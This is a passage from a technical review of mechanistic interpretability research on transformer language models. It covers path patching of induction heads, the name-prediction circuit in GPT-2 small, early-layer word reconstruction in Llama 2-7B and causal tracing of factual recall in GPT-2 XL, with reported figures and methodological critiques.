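To test a hypothesis, they kept the original text on the routes it lists and fed a random other text into the routes it calls unimportant. They then measured how much the model's loss changed at each token. If $U$ is the average absolute change, and $T$ is the average change when every route through the two induction heads receives the random text, then

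$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{U}{T}$$

$T$ was 0.702 per token. A score of 100% means the loss at every token matches the original model's, and 0% means the hypothesis is no more accurate than the claim that the induction heads do nothing.

| Input of the induction heads | Initial hypothesis | After the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
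| key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| all three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The textbook explanation, with all three claims combined, accounts for little more than a quarter of what these two heads do. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of its embedding to the stream. In their first revision, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed the induction heads to use these copies as well as the embedding for the value and the query, and both scores rose by more than 20 percentage points. For the key, they allowed the preceding token to arrive through any first-layer head but excluded earlier tokens, and this change helped very little.

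Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, which would let the induction heads match, for example, two or three tokens in a row instead of one. Using a window of three tokens for both the query and the key raised the combined score to 55.2%. The researchers then looked at individual tokens where their hypothesis still failed and concluded that head 1.5 also raises the logits of tokens that have already appeared and tend to repeat, whatever came before them. The unexplained change in loss was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907 on text where induction helps, and 0.777 against 1.444 on text where any copying from earlier helps. Letting the key of head 1.5 depend on the token it attends to raised the combined score to 73.5%.

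So even in a two-layer model without MLPs, the first-layer heads affect the induction heads through all three inputs. Removing the whole first attention layer would disturb both what the induction heads copy and where they attend. The scores measure whether the listed routes are sufficient, not how much damage losing a single head would do. If two first-layer heads carry the same information, keeping only one of them could give a high score, even though removing that one could do little harm.

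### Measuring composition from the weights

Path patching requires a set of texts and a hypothesis about which routes matter. Elhage and colleagues also introduced a composition score that requires neither, because it uses only the weight matrices. Let $W = W_O W_V$ be the matrix that turns the stream an earlier head attends to into that head's output, and let $R = W_Q^\top W_K$ be the matrix inside a later head's attention score. For key composition, the score is

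$$C = \frac{\lVert R W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the later head's key ignores every direction in which the earlier head writes. It is larger the more the directions that carry most of the earlier head's output coincide with those to which the later head is most sensitive. For query composition, $R$ is transposed, and for value composition it is the later head's own $W_O W_V$. If the two heads were oriented at random, the average of $C^2$ would be $1/d$, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

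Elhage and colleagues used the score on a few heads. Wang (not the lead author of the name-prediction study) calculated it for every pair of heads in seven models, from GPT-2 small to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs had a key connection clearly stronger than chance, and 61% had such a query connection. Only 25% had such a value connection, and 65% had one clearly weaker than chance. The weights therefore allow early heads to steer later attention much more than they allow them to pass on content for later heads to copy.

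Wang kept only the exceptional connections, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. In the resulting map, most heads in the first two layers had outputs that many later heads can use, and the median connection spanned five layers. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, was the strongest key-composition input to all five of the model's induction heads. Wang found this without running any text through the model.

The heads in the very first layer complicate this picture because, on balance, they have weaker connections than chance to heads in layers 1 to 7, but strong ones to heads in layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding. They can therefore change the logits directly. If their direct effect on a correct answer is small, they probably raise and lower many logits without favouring the right token on a given prompt. We can't check this from the map, which covers the whole vocabulary at once.

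To check that the connections matter, Wang grouped the heads by how strongly they connect and ablated the group of 30 that contains all five induction heads. Each test prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. A model with working induction has a much lower loss on the copy than on the first block. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30 heads from the same layers. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. Wang describes the other 25 as having almost no effect individually, so most of their contribution appears only when several are ablated together.

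The ablation confirms the group as a whole, but not the individual connections inside it. Wang states that the map shows which connections the weights permit, not which ones the model uses on a particular text.

### Name prediction in GPT-2 small, traced backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John", and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, as in their mean ablations.

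They worked backwards from the logits. At each stage, they patched from every earlier head into the heads they had just found, and kept the earlier heads for which this lowered the logit difference. The table shows the main groups in the order they found them.

| Group | Heads | Where they add their output | Where they attend | What their output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the logits |
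| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | the token after the first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |

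The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this by calculating what each head would add to the logits if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover that attended to "John" would therefore promote "John" rather than "Mary". On average, the three heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and Wang and colleagues next investigated why.

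The information that "John" is repeated must reach the name movers through their query at the final "to". The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" can't carry it, because the model can only use the repetition from the second "John" onwards. Wang and colleagues patched every head into these queries and found the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

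The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention (0.51 on average) on the second "John". Their output carries one signal for which name was repeated and another for where that name first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Swapping the positions of "Mary" and the first "John", for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal intact. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

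| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| from a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. The effects of the two signals roughly add, and position matters more. The logit difference is approximately $2.31P + 0.99N$, where $P$ and $N$ are the position and name signals, each equal to 1 when original and −1 when reversed, with $N = 0$ for a random name. The position signal seems to be relative, because the logit difference barely changed when the researchers took the signal from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John".

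Four heads in layers 7 and 8 can thus reverse the model's answer, mostly by changing where three later heads, the name movers, attend. Of these seven heads, only the name movers stand out when ranked by direct effect on the output.

### How the earliest heads affect the answer

The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so the duplicate-token and induction heads have to put the information about its position at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in these heads' outputs, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing only the name in these outputs had less than 8% of the effect. The early heads mainly supply the position, and the S-inhibition heads can get the name directly from the token they attend to.

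Reversing the position signal in the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 4.54, from 3.55 to −0.99. By this measure, the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads accounts for about four points. What these heads add at the second "John" has no direct effect on the prediction at "to", but its total effect is larger than the model's original 3.55-point preference for the right name, which makes this an extreme case of the original puzzle.

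Head 2.2 is even further from the output. It adds its vector at the token after the first "John", which is "went" in the example. This changes the key that the induction heads use, and so changes what they add at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads copy that output to the token "to", where it changes the name movers' queries. The chain uses key, value and query composition in turn, and only the last step changes a logit. Head 4.11 has the same role, and it later ranked first in the weight-based map for key composition with the induction heads.

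A single head can also affect the answer through routes that oppose each other. The duplicate-token heads help the correct answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads but hurt it through their keys. Ablating such a head shows only the net effect. The smallest contribution of any head in the circuit was only about 1% of the original logit difference, and Wang and colleagues often had to remove similar heads first to see any effect.

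If this account is right, the model should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that her name also appeared twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. The extra sentence alone doesn't cause the errors, because the model did as well as before when that sentence repeated "John" instead. In that case the logit difference was 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time.

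The evidence is weakest for the earliest heads. Because the path patching froze attention heads but let MLPs recompute, a "direct" path between two heads can run through any MLPs between them. There is only one MLP between an S-inhibition head in layer 8 and a name mover in layer 9, but there are eight between head 0.1 and that S-inhibition head. One or more of those eight may well have transformed the duplicate signal, since the model can't do the task at all when every MLP after the first is knocked out. The trace therefore shows that head 0.1 affects the S-inhibition heads without going through other attention heads, but not that they use its output in its original form.

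The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including backups that take over when the name movers are removed. With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, it keeps 87% of the logit difference. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 points, so the circuit leaves out something the model uses.

### A two-layer model trained on the same task

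GPT-2 small has to predict all kinds of text, and its way of choosing a name may be more roundabout than the task requires. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers only on a symbolic version of the name task. Each sequence gives two names, repeats one of them and ends with a marker, after which the model must produce the other name. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream is only eight numbers wide.

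A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Neither head can receive the other's output, so choosing the right name does not require composition between heads. However, a two-layer model with one head per layer did learn to rely on composition. Its first head collects information about the names at the repeated name's position, and its second head attends there from the final marker. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small collect what earlier heads have added at the second "John".

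Adhikari then subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. The first head's output still reached the unembedding through the residual stream, so each test left its direct effect intact and removed only one indirect route.

| Route removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| query | about 100% |
| value | about 93% |
| key | about 27% |

The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", but by these figures the value matters far more than the key. The three drops add up to 220%, so they can't be separate shares of one total. Losing either the query or the value is enough to make the model fail.

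An accuracy near zero is also worse than missing information alone would explain. A model that could not tell which name was repeated could still guess between the two and be right half the time. Adhikari's single-head model behaved much like this, giving each name a probability of about 0.5. Removing the query route must therefore have made the second head's output systematically wrong. Subtracting the first head's output is zero ablation on one route, and the second head had never been trained on a query without it. Replacing the first head's output with its output from another sequence would show how much of the drop comes from the lost information and how much from the unfamiliar input.

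### Head L24 H18 in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found the same kind of steering in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU when it must give the letter of the right answer. It scored 68% in this format, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would give.

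They first used direct logit attribution to find the components that raise the logit of the correct letter relative to the other three. Out of thousands of heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. They then measured each component's total effect by replacing its output with its output on a question with a different correct answer. The total effects were only loosely related to the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) had a total effect far larger than its direct effect.

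L24 H18 attends from the final token to the text of the correct answer and brings information about it to the end of the prompt. Later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, use this information in their queries to attend to the matching letter, which they copy to the output. The most important of these, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect in the model. L24 H18 plays about the same role for the correct letter heads as the S-inhibition heads play for the name movers in GPT-2 small, and most of L24 H18's total effect comes through the correct letter heads.

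Token order again explains why early heads would naturally act through the query. In "(B) people came to believe more in science and technology", the letter comes before the answer, so its key can't encode whether that answer is right. Lieberum and colleagues note that the key could still encode whether an earlier option was right, so the keys may contribute something. To see what the correct letter heads respond to, they split each query and each key into its average over many prompts and a prompt-specific part. This splits the attention score into four products, and only the product of the two prompt-specific parts carried significant information about the correct letter. Three dimensions were enough to represent those parts with no loss of performance on these questions. The steering signal can therefore be very small compared with the whole stream, which is another reason the size of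 an early output is a poor guide to its importance.

L24 H18 adds its output at the last token and affects later heads through the query there. This is also the route that seemed most likely in the smaller Chinchilla model, where McGrath and colleagues replaced outputs only at the last token and still found large indirect effects in early layers. But layer 24 is almost a third of the way through the network, so this example doesn't show that the very first layers work the same way.

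The search would also have missed many heads like L24 H18. Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects only for the 45 components with the largest direct effects, so they could notice L24 H18 in that comparison only because it also affects the logits directly. A head that acts entirely through other heads, like 0.1 in GPT-2 small, would not have been among the 45. They traced some inputs of the correct letter heads further back, but they describe that part of the circuit as preliminary.

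## Building word representations in the first layers of GPT-2 small and Llama 2-7B

A head can attend to a name or copy it only if the residual stream represents that name in a form the head can use. One hypothesis is that the first layers, rather than the embedding, provide this form. They would turn raw token vectors into representations that later layers can use, and combine the pieces of words that are split into several tokens. Such layers would matter for almost every prediction, even if they rarely promoted the right next token directly. Lad and colleagues reached a similar view by deleting layers, but deletion can't show what the missing layer supplied.

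### The first MLP of GPT-2 small

Researchers working with GPT-2 held an informal version of this idea with only moderate confidence. They regarded the first MLP as part of the embedding, because ablating it ruins the model's performance while ablating any other MLP does not. Wang and colleagues measured this on the name task. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. Knocking out the other eleven together lowered the logit difference from about 3.6 to −1.1, a drop similar to that from knocking out the first alone.

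These were mean ablations, so the model lost only the part of the first MLP's output that was specific to "Mary" and "John". Nearly all of the damage must be indirect, because the MLP has no direct effect on the prediction at the positions of the two names, and at the final "to" it has received little information about either name. A model that only lacked information about the names should score close to zero, so the negative score suggests that later components respond to the remaining signals in a misleading way.

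*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences such as "1 2 3". Two MLPs, the first and the tenth, were highly important. When the researchers translated the residual stream into tokens just before the tenth MLP, they usually got the last number in the prompt, and just after it they got the next number in the sequence. They had no such evidence for the first MLP and suggested only that it may act as a "further embedding".

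McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *Copy Suppression*. They ran GPT-2 small on 3,000 documents and subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream as soon as the first MLP had added its output. The average loss was 3.044, compared with 3.047 for the intact model. The other eleven layers therefore don't need the raw embedding, and any information they use about the current token must come from the first layer's output.

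A possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A token's embedding therefore tends to raise the logit of that token, which would make the model repeat itself. The first MLP can represent the token in other directions, which later heads can use without this side effect. This can't be the whole explanation if the first MLP has the same role in Pythia, where the two matrices are separate.

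### Later heads that use the first MLP's output

McDougall and colleagues call the first MLP's output for a single token, computed without any attention, the token's "effective embedding". They used it to explain head 10.7, which lowers the logit of a word the model is about to repeat. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

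The head's weights fit this account when its input is the effective embedding. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a query made from a token's unembedding vector matches the key made from that token's effective embedding better than any other token's key. In 84.70% of cases, the token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. So the head can use a vector from the first layer, ten layers earlier, both to find the word and to determine which logit to lower.

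On real text, the effective embedding is only part of what the head uses. McDougall and colleagues took passages where head 10.7 was most useful and kept only the part of its key input that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to the relevant words, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The median drop was 0.06 when they instead replaced the key input with the stream from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and to the start of the text. The layers between the effective embedding and the head therefore develop the representation further, partly without using context.

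Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found a simpler case. A successor head attends to a token such as "Monday" and raises the logit of the next item in its sequence, "Tuesday". They found such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, by multiplying out a short path through the weights:

$$W_U \, W_O W_V \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The matrix $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, $W_O W_V$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the numbers, days, months and letters tested.

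Gould and colleagues then tested the first MLP's output without the successor head. They took the stream after the first MLP in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B and translated it into a prediction with a tuned lens, a trained map from intermediate streams to next-token scores. The next item in the sequence was the top prediction less than 1% of the time. The top prediction was usually a common continuation, such as "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday". The first MLP's output therefore has a direct effect, but on the wrong token for this task, and only the successor head turns that output into "Monday".

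That output still contains the token's identity, however. Gould and colleagues trained a linear map to apply to it before the unembedding, and this recovered the correct token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens held out from training. Direct logit attribution would miss this information because it applies the unembedding without such a map.

The first MLP's output also represents properties common to related tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the outputs for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share a component that corresponds to the last digit of a token's place in its sequence. A probe trained only on numerals from 0 to 500 identified that digit for 94 of 102 number words, months, days and Roman numerals. The raw embeddings may already contain some of this structure, so the MLP may not produce all of it.

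### Artificially split words in Llama 2-7B

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary and splits any word outside that vocabulary into pieces. For example, GPT-2 receives "sapiens" as "sap" and "iens". In detokenization, the model combines these pieces into a representation of the whole word, usually at the last piece, because that is the first position where all of them are available.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this process in Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially, so that the model processed "poor", for example, both as one token and as "po" plus "or". The unsplit version served as the reference for what the model should reconstruct. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and the residual stream at the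 unsplit word, both taken from the second-to-last layer. The closer the value is to 1, the better the model has reconstructed the word.

Some splits work much better than others. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after "advanced", including "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter made thousands of pairs of split words, each with one word whose split worked and one whose split failed. The two words shared their last piece in half the experiment and their first piece in the other half.

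They then copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run. They measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is the similarity to the unsplit version of the successful word. For instance, if the failed run is "err" plus "or", the patch should make the model represent "poor" instead of "error". The key results come from Layer 1, which is the second layer because Busigin and Pinter count from zero.

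| Pairs | Example | Pairs tested | Closed by Layer 1 attention | Closed by MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same last piece | po + or, err + or | 6,409 | 53% | at most 28% (Layer 2) |
| same first piece | fo + lder, fo + od | 6,254 | 1% | 53% (Layer 1) |

When the last piece is the same, the two words differ only at the previous position, so attention has to move that difference to the last position. Patching before Layer 1 had no effect, and patching Layer 1 attention closed more of the gap than patching any other single component in any layer. When the first piece is the same, attention moves almost the same vector in both runs (average cosine similarity 0.95), so patching it has almost no effect. The difference between success and failure then appears in the MLP's output, which depends on both the last piece and what attention has added.

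Attention in Layer 1 also moves information between ordinary words. To see how much of the effect was specific to split words, Busigin and Pinter also patched word pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". Since two words have no single-token version, they compared each patched run with the successful run. On this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for word pairs.

### A weak signal carried by values

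Three of the 32 attention heads in Layer 1 account for most of its effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%, so measuring each head separately would underestimate their combined effect.

When Busigin and Pinter patched the heads' inputs instead, almost all of the effect came through the values at the first piece. Patching queries, keys or whole attention patterns did almost nothing. Attention here mostly supplies content for an MLP to use, whereas in induction and name prediction, early heads mattered largely because they changed where later heads attend.

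Detokenization still depends on queries and keys, because the heads need them to attend to the previous piece. Patching can't show this because the heads attend to that piece in both runs. The experiment was almost certain to find no effect for queries. Both words end in the same piece, and before Layer 1 that position has received little from the piece before it, so the queries are nearly identical. The null result for keys is more informative because the first pieces differ.

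The three heads' outputs have a mean cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The alignment is therefore real on average, but it is slight. Since $0.053^2 \approx 0.003$, only about 0.3% of a typical output's squared length lies in the direction of that embedding.

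Busigin and Pinter describe this as a small nudge that the MLP then uses to assemble the word. How far a head's output points towards the word moderately predicts whether the model reconstructs it (a rank correlation of 0.52), but the cosine doesn't show that the MLP uses this part of the output rather than the other 99.7%. Someone comparing these heads' outputs with the finished word could easily overlook them, even though the whole attention output closes more than half the gap.

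To test whether the MLP was necessary, Busigin and Pinter zeroed its output in Layer 1 at the last piece of each word that the model normally reconstructs well. Canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP, and zeroing the MLP in Layer 0 lowered it by a similar amount. After Layer 3, zeroing any one MLP left canonicity above 0.93. But 0.78 is still far above the roughly 0.43 at which failed runs started in the patching experiments, so other components must contribute substantially to the word's representation or compensate for the loss.

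They also multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly up to the normal strength and fell smoothly beyond it. They take this as evidence against the MLP looking up a stored word once the right pieces are present, since a lookup should produce a sudden jump. But scaling the output doesn't change how the MLP computed it. Scaling a single vector returned by a lookup could also give a smooth curve, so this test alone doesn't rule out a lookup.

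### Longer words and other models

Words with more pieces need more layers, but not in proportion. For each word length, Busigin and Pinter changed only the first piece and patched the whole stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. Patching closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words, by Layer 5 for three-piece words, and by Layer 6 for six-piece words.

The middle pieces pass information along. When the researchers replaced the streams at all of these positions with those from the failed run, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, starting roughly one layer later with each successive piece. An early output at the first piece may therefore pass through several positions before it affects the whole word's representation.

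The same two stages, attention and then an MLP, appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. The table gives results for two-piece words that share a last piece, after patching the whole residual stream at that piece.

| How the model represents position | Models | Gap closed after Layer 1 | First layer to close 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotary | GPT-J 6B, Llama 2-7B, Gemma 2 2B, three sizes of Pythia | 52–83% | 1–3 |
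| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 51% | 5 |
| learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two sizes of OPT | 2–26% | 5–10 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi both make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Models with learned absolute positions have a separate vector for each position and must work out distances from these vectors. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this makes it harder for an early head to attend precisely to the previous token. They haven't tested this explanation, but the two groups of models overlap in size, depth, tokenizer and training data. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training set, yet patching after Layer 1 closed 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, so position encoding isn't the only difference between them.

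In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, and it took until Layer 7 to close 80%. If GPT-2 small is similar, joining pieces into words can't explain much of its first MLP's importance. That MLP would matter mainly because it re-encodes single tokens, and the next several layers would build the words.

### The weights of GPT-2's first attention layer

The first attention layer of GPT-2 small does have weights suited to joining pieces. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed this without running the model on any text. In the first layer, the stream is just the token's embedding $e$ plus a learned position vector $p$, divided by its size $\sigma$. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, before the usual scaling, therefore splits into six terms:

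$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top R e_j + p_i^\top R p_j + p_i^\top R e_j + e_i^\top R p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b \cdot e_j + b \cdot p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

$R$ is the same matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ as in the composition score, and $b$ comes from the constant that GPT-2 adds to each query. The constant added to each key drops out because it changes every score by the same amount.

The first term, $e_i^\top R e_j$, measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. With "iens" as the current token, the two highest-scoring tokens in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which combine with it to form "sapiens" and "Aliens". With "Jackson", the top five were versions of "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

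They then tested whether each head gives high scores to token pairs that often occur next to each other in real text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, head 7 scored 0.88, head 11 scored 0.81, and head 1 scored 0.40. Head 1 gives its highest scores to copies of the current token. This fits its role in the name task, where it attends from the second "John" to the first.

A head that joins pieces also has to attend more to nearby tokens. The term $b \cdot p_j$ rises steadily with position, and since a token cannot attend to later tokens, this favours the most recent ones. The term $p_i^\top R p_j$ oscillates but is also high for nearby tokens. On real text, head 7 did attend mostly to the nearest tokens, as the two terms predict. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token, because its bias toward identical tokens outweighed its bias toward nearby ones.

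This analysis shows where the heads attend, but not what they copy or whether later layers use it. The ranking test also counts frequent pairs of whole words, so it can't distinguish joining "sap" and "iens" from linking "Michael" and "Jackson". Kamoda and colleagues note that a word that is already a single token needs no joining, so something should turn off attention to its neighbours, but they haven't found what does. They also expect later layers to take part in detokenization, which agrees with the slow build-up in the larger GPT-2 models.

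### What canonicity leaves out

Canonicity compares the model's representation of a split word with its representation of the same word unsplit. A model might score low even if it uses the split word correctly, because it might represent the word differently. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee the same prediction, because the remaining difference may lie in the few directions that affect the next token. The model's top prediction matched the one for the unsplit word in 78% of the best-scoring fifth of splits and 24% of the worst-scoring fifth.

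Busigin and Pinter therefore checked whether their two main patches also changed predictions. For the successful words, the table shows how often the model's top next-token prediction was the token that followed the unsplit word.

| Patch | Failed split | Patched from an unrelated word | Patched from the successful split | Successful split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention, same last piece | 3.5% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 60.4% |
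| Layer 1 MLP, same first piece | 1.9% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 64.0% |

Each patch closed about 40% of the gap in predictions, somewhat less than the 53% it closed in similarity. Both interventions therefore affect the model's predictions. There is no such measurement for zero-ablation, so the fall from 0.95 to 0.78 doesn't show how many predictions the model would get wrong.

None of these experiments compares direct with indirect effects on the logits. Patching measures total effects, and in the prediction test the word comes at the end of the prompt, so an early layer's output could also affect the logits directly.

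The main experiments also use isolated words. To test words in context, Busigin and Pinter put split words into Wikipedia sentences and tried to predict from the residual stream after Layer 2 whether the model would reconstruct each word. A single direction fitted on isolated words ranked a word the model reconstructed above one it didn't in 91% of pairs, so the early signal also exists in ordinary sentences. But this result is a correlation, and they didn't repeat the patching in these sentences.

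The method compares a split word with its single-token version, so it doesn't work for words that are always split, such as rare words, technical terms and many proper names.

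## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL through later MLPs

A model that represents the name "Space Needle" well must still connect it to the city to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, makes this connection. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers add facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt. If this is right, early layers matter because they supply the representation those MLPs use.

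### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject and tests which hidden states can undo the damage. A hidden state is the residual stream at one token after one layer. The method uses three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every hidden state (the clean run).
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and let the model compute everything else as usual (the corrupted run).
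3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one hidden state with its value from the clean run. Everything after it recomputes (the restored run).

If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer in each run, then

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The average indirect effect is the mean of the second quantity over many facts. Here, as in the work of Vig and colleagues, "indirect effect" means what McGrath and colleagues would call the total effect. At the subject's tokens, all of this effect is also indirect in McGrath and colleagues' sense.

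Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single state at layer 15 of the last subject token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would make the gain 6.5 points.)

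They then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring the output from a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs from ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| Restored | Token | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| one hidden state, layer 15 | last subject token | 8.7 points |
| ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | last subject token | 6.6 points |
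| ten attention outputs | last subject token | 1.6 points |
| ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | last token of the prompt | about 8 points |

Late attention had a large effect at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model computes its prediction there. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers, at a token that may be far from the end. This effect seems to come mainly from MLPs, and the weak effect of single layers suggests that many of them build up the information together.

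The last subject token isn't always the important one, though an average over 1,000 facts hides the exceptions. In the prompt about Mitsubishi Electric's location, the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered, not the one at "Electric". In the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame".

### Freezing the later MLPs

A restored state might affect the answer because later attention copies it directly, or because later MLPs at the same token first turn it into something more useful. Meng and colleagues separated these routes by "severing" the MLPs:

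1. In the corrupted run, save the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. Repeat the corrupted run, restore the clean state at one layer of that token, and measure the indirect effect.
3. Restore the same state again, but freeze all later MLPs at that token at their saved, corrupted outputs. Attention still recomputes, and so do the MLPs at other tokens. Measure the indirect effect again.

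The drop from step 2 to step 3 shows how much of the state's effect depends on later MLPs at the same token. Freezing those MLPs eliminated the effect in the lowest layers but made little difference in the higher layers. Early states apparently identify the subject, but only later states contain the answer in a form that attention can copy.

When the researchers froze the attention outputs at the last subject token instead, they found no such change between lower and higher layers. This test did not freeze the attention that copies information from the subject to the end of the prompt, because that attention adds its output at a different token.

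A follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), repeated both tests on GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, using 501 facts. Freezing the MLPs again greatly reduced the effect of early states, and this reduction shrank after layer 8. Freezing attention didn't shift the curve.

The gap must narrow somewhat as the state is restored at later layers, because fewer MLPs remain to be frozen, and none remain after the final layer. The evidence is instead that the gap in GPT-J began to close when about 20 of the 28 MLPs still remained, and that freezing attention produced no similar gap.

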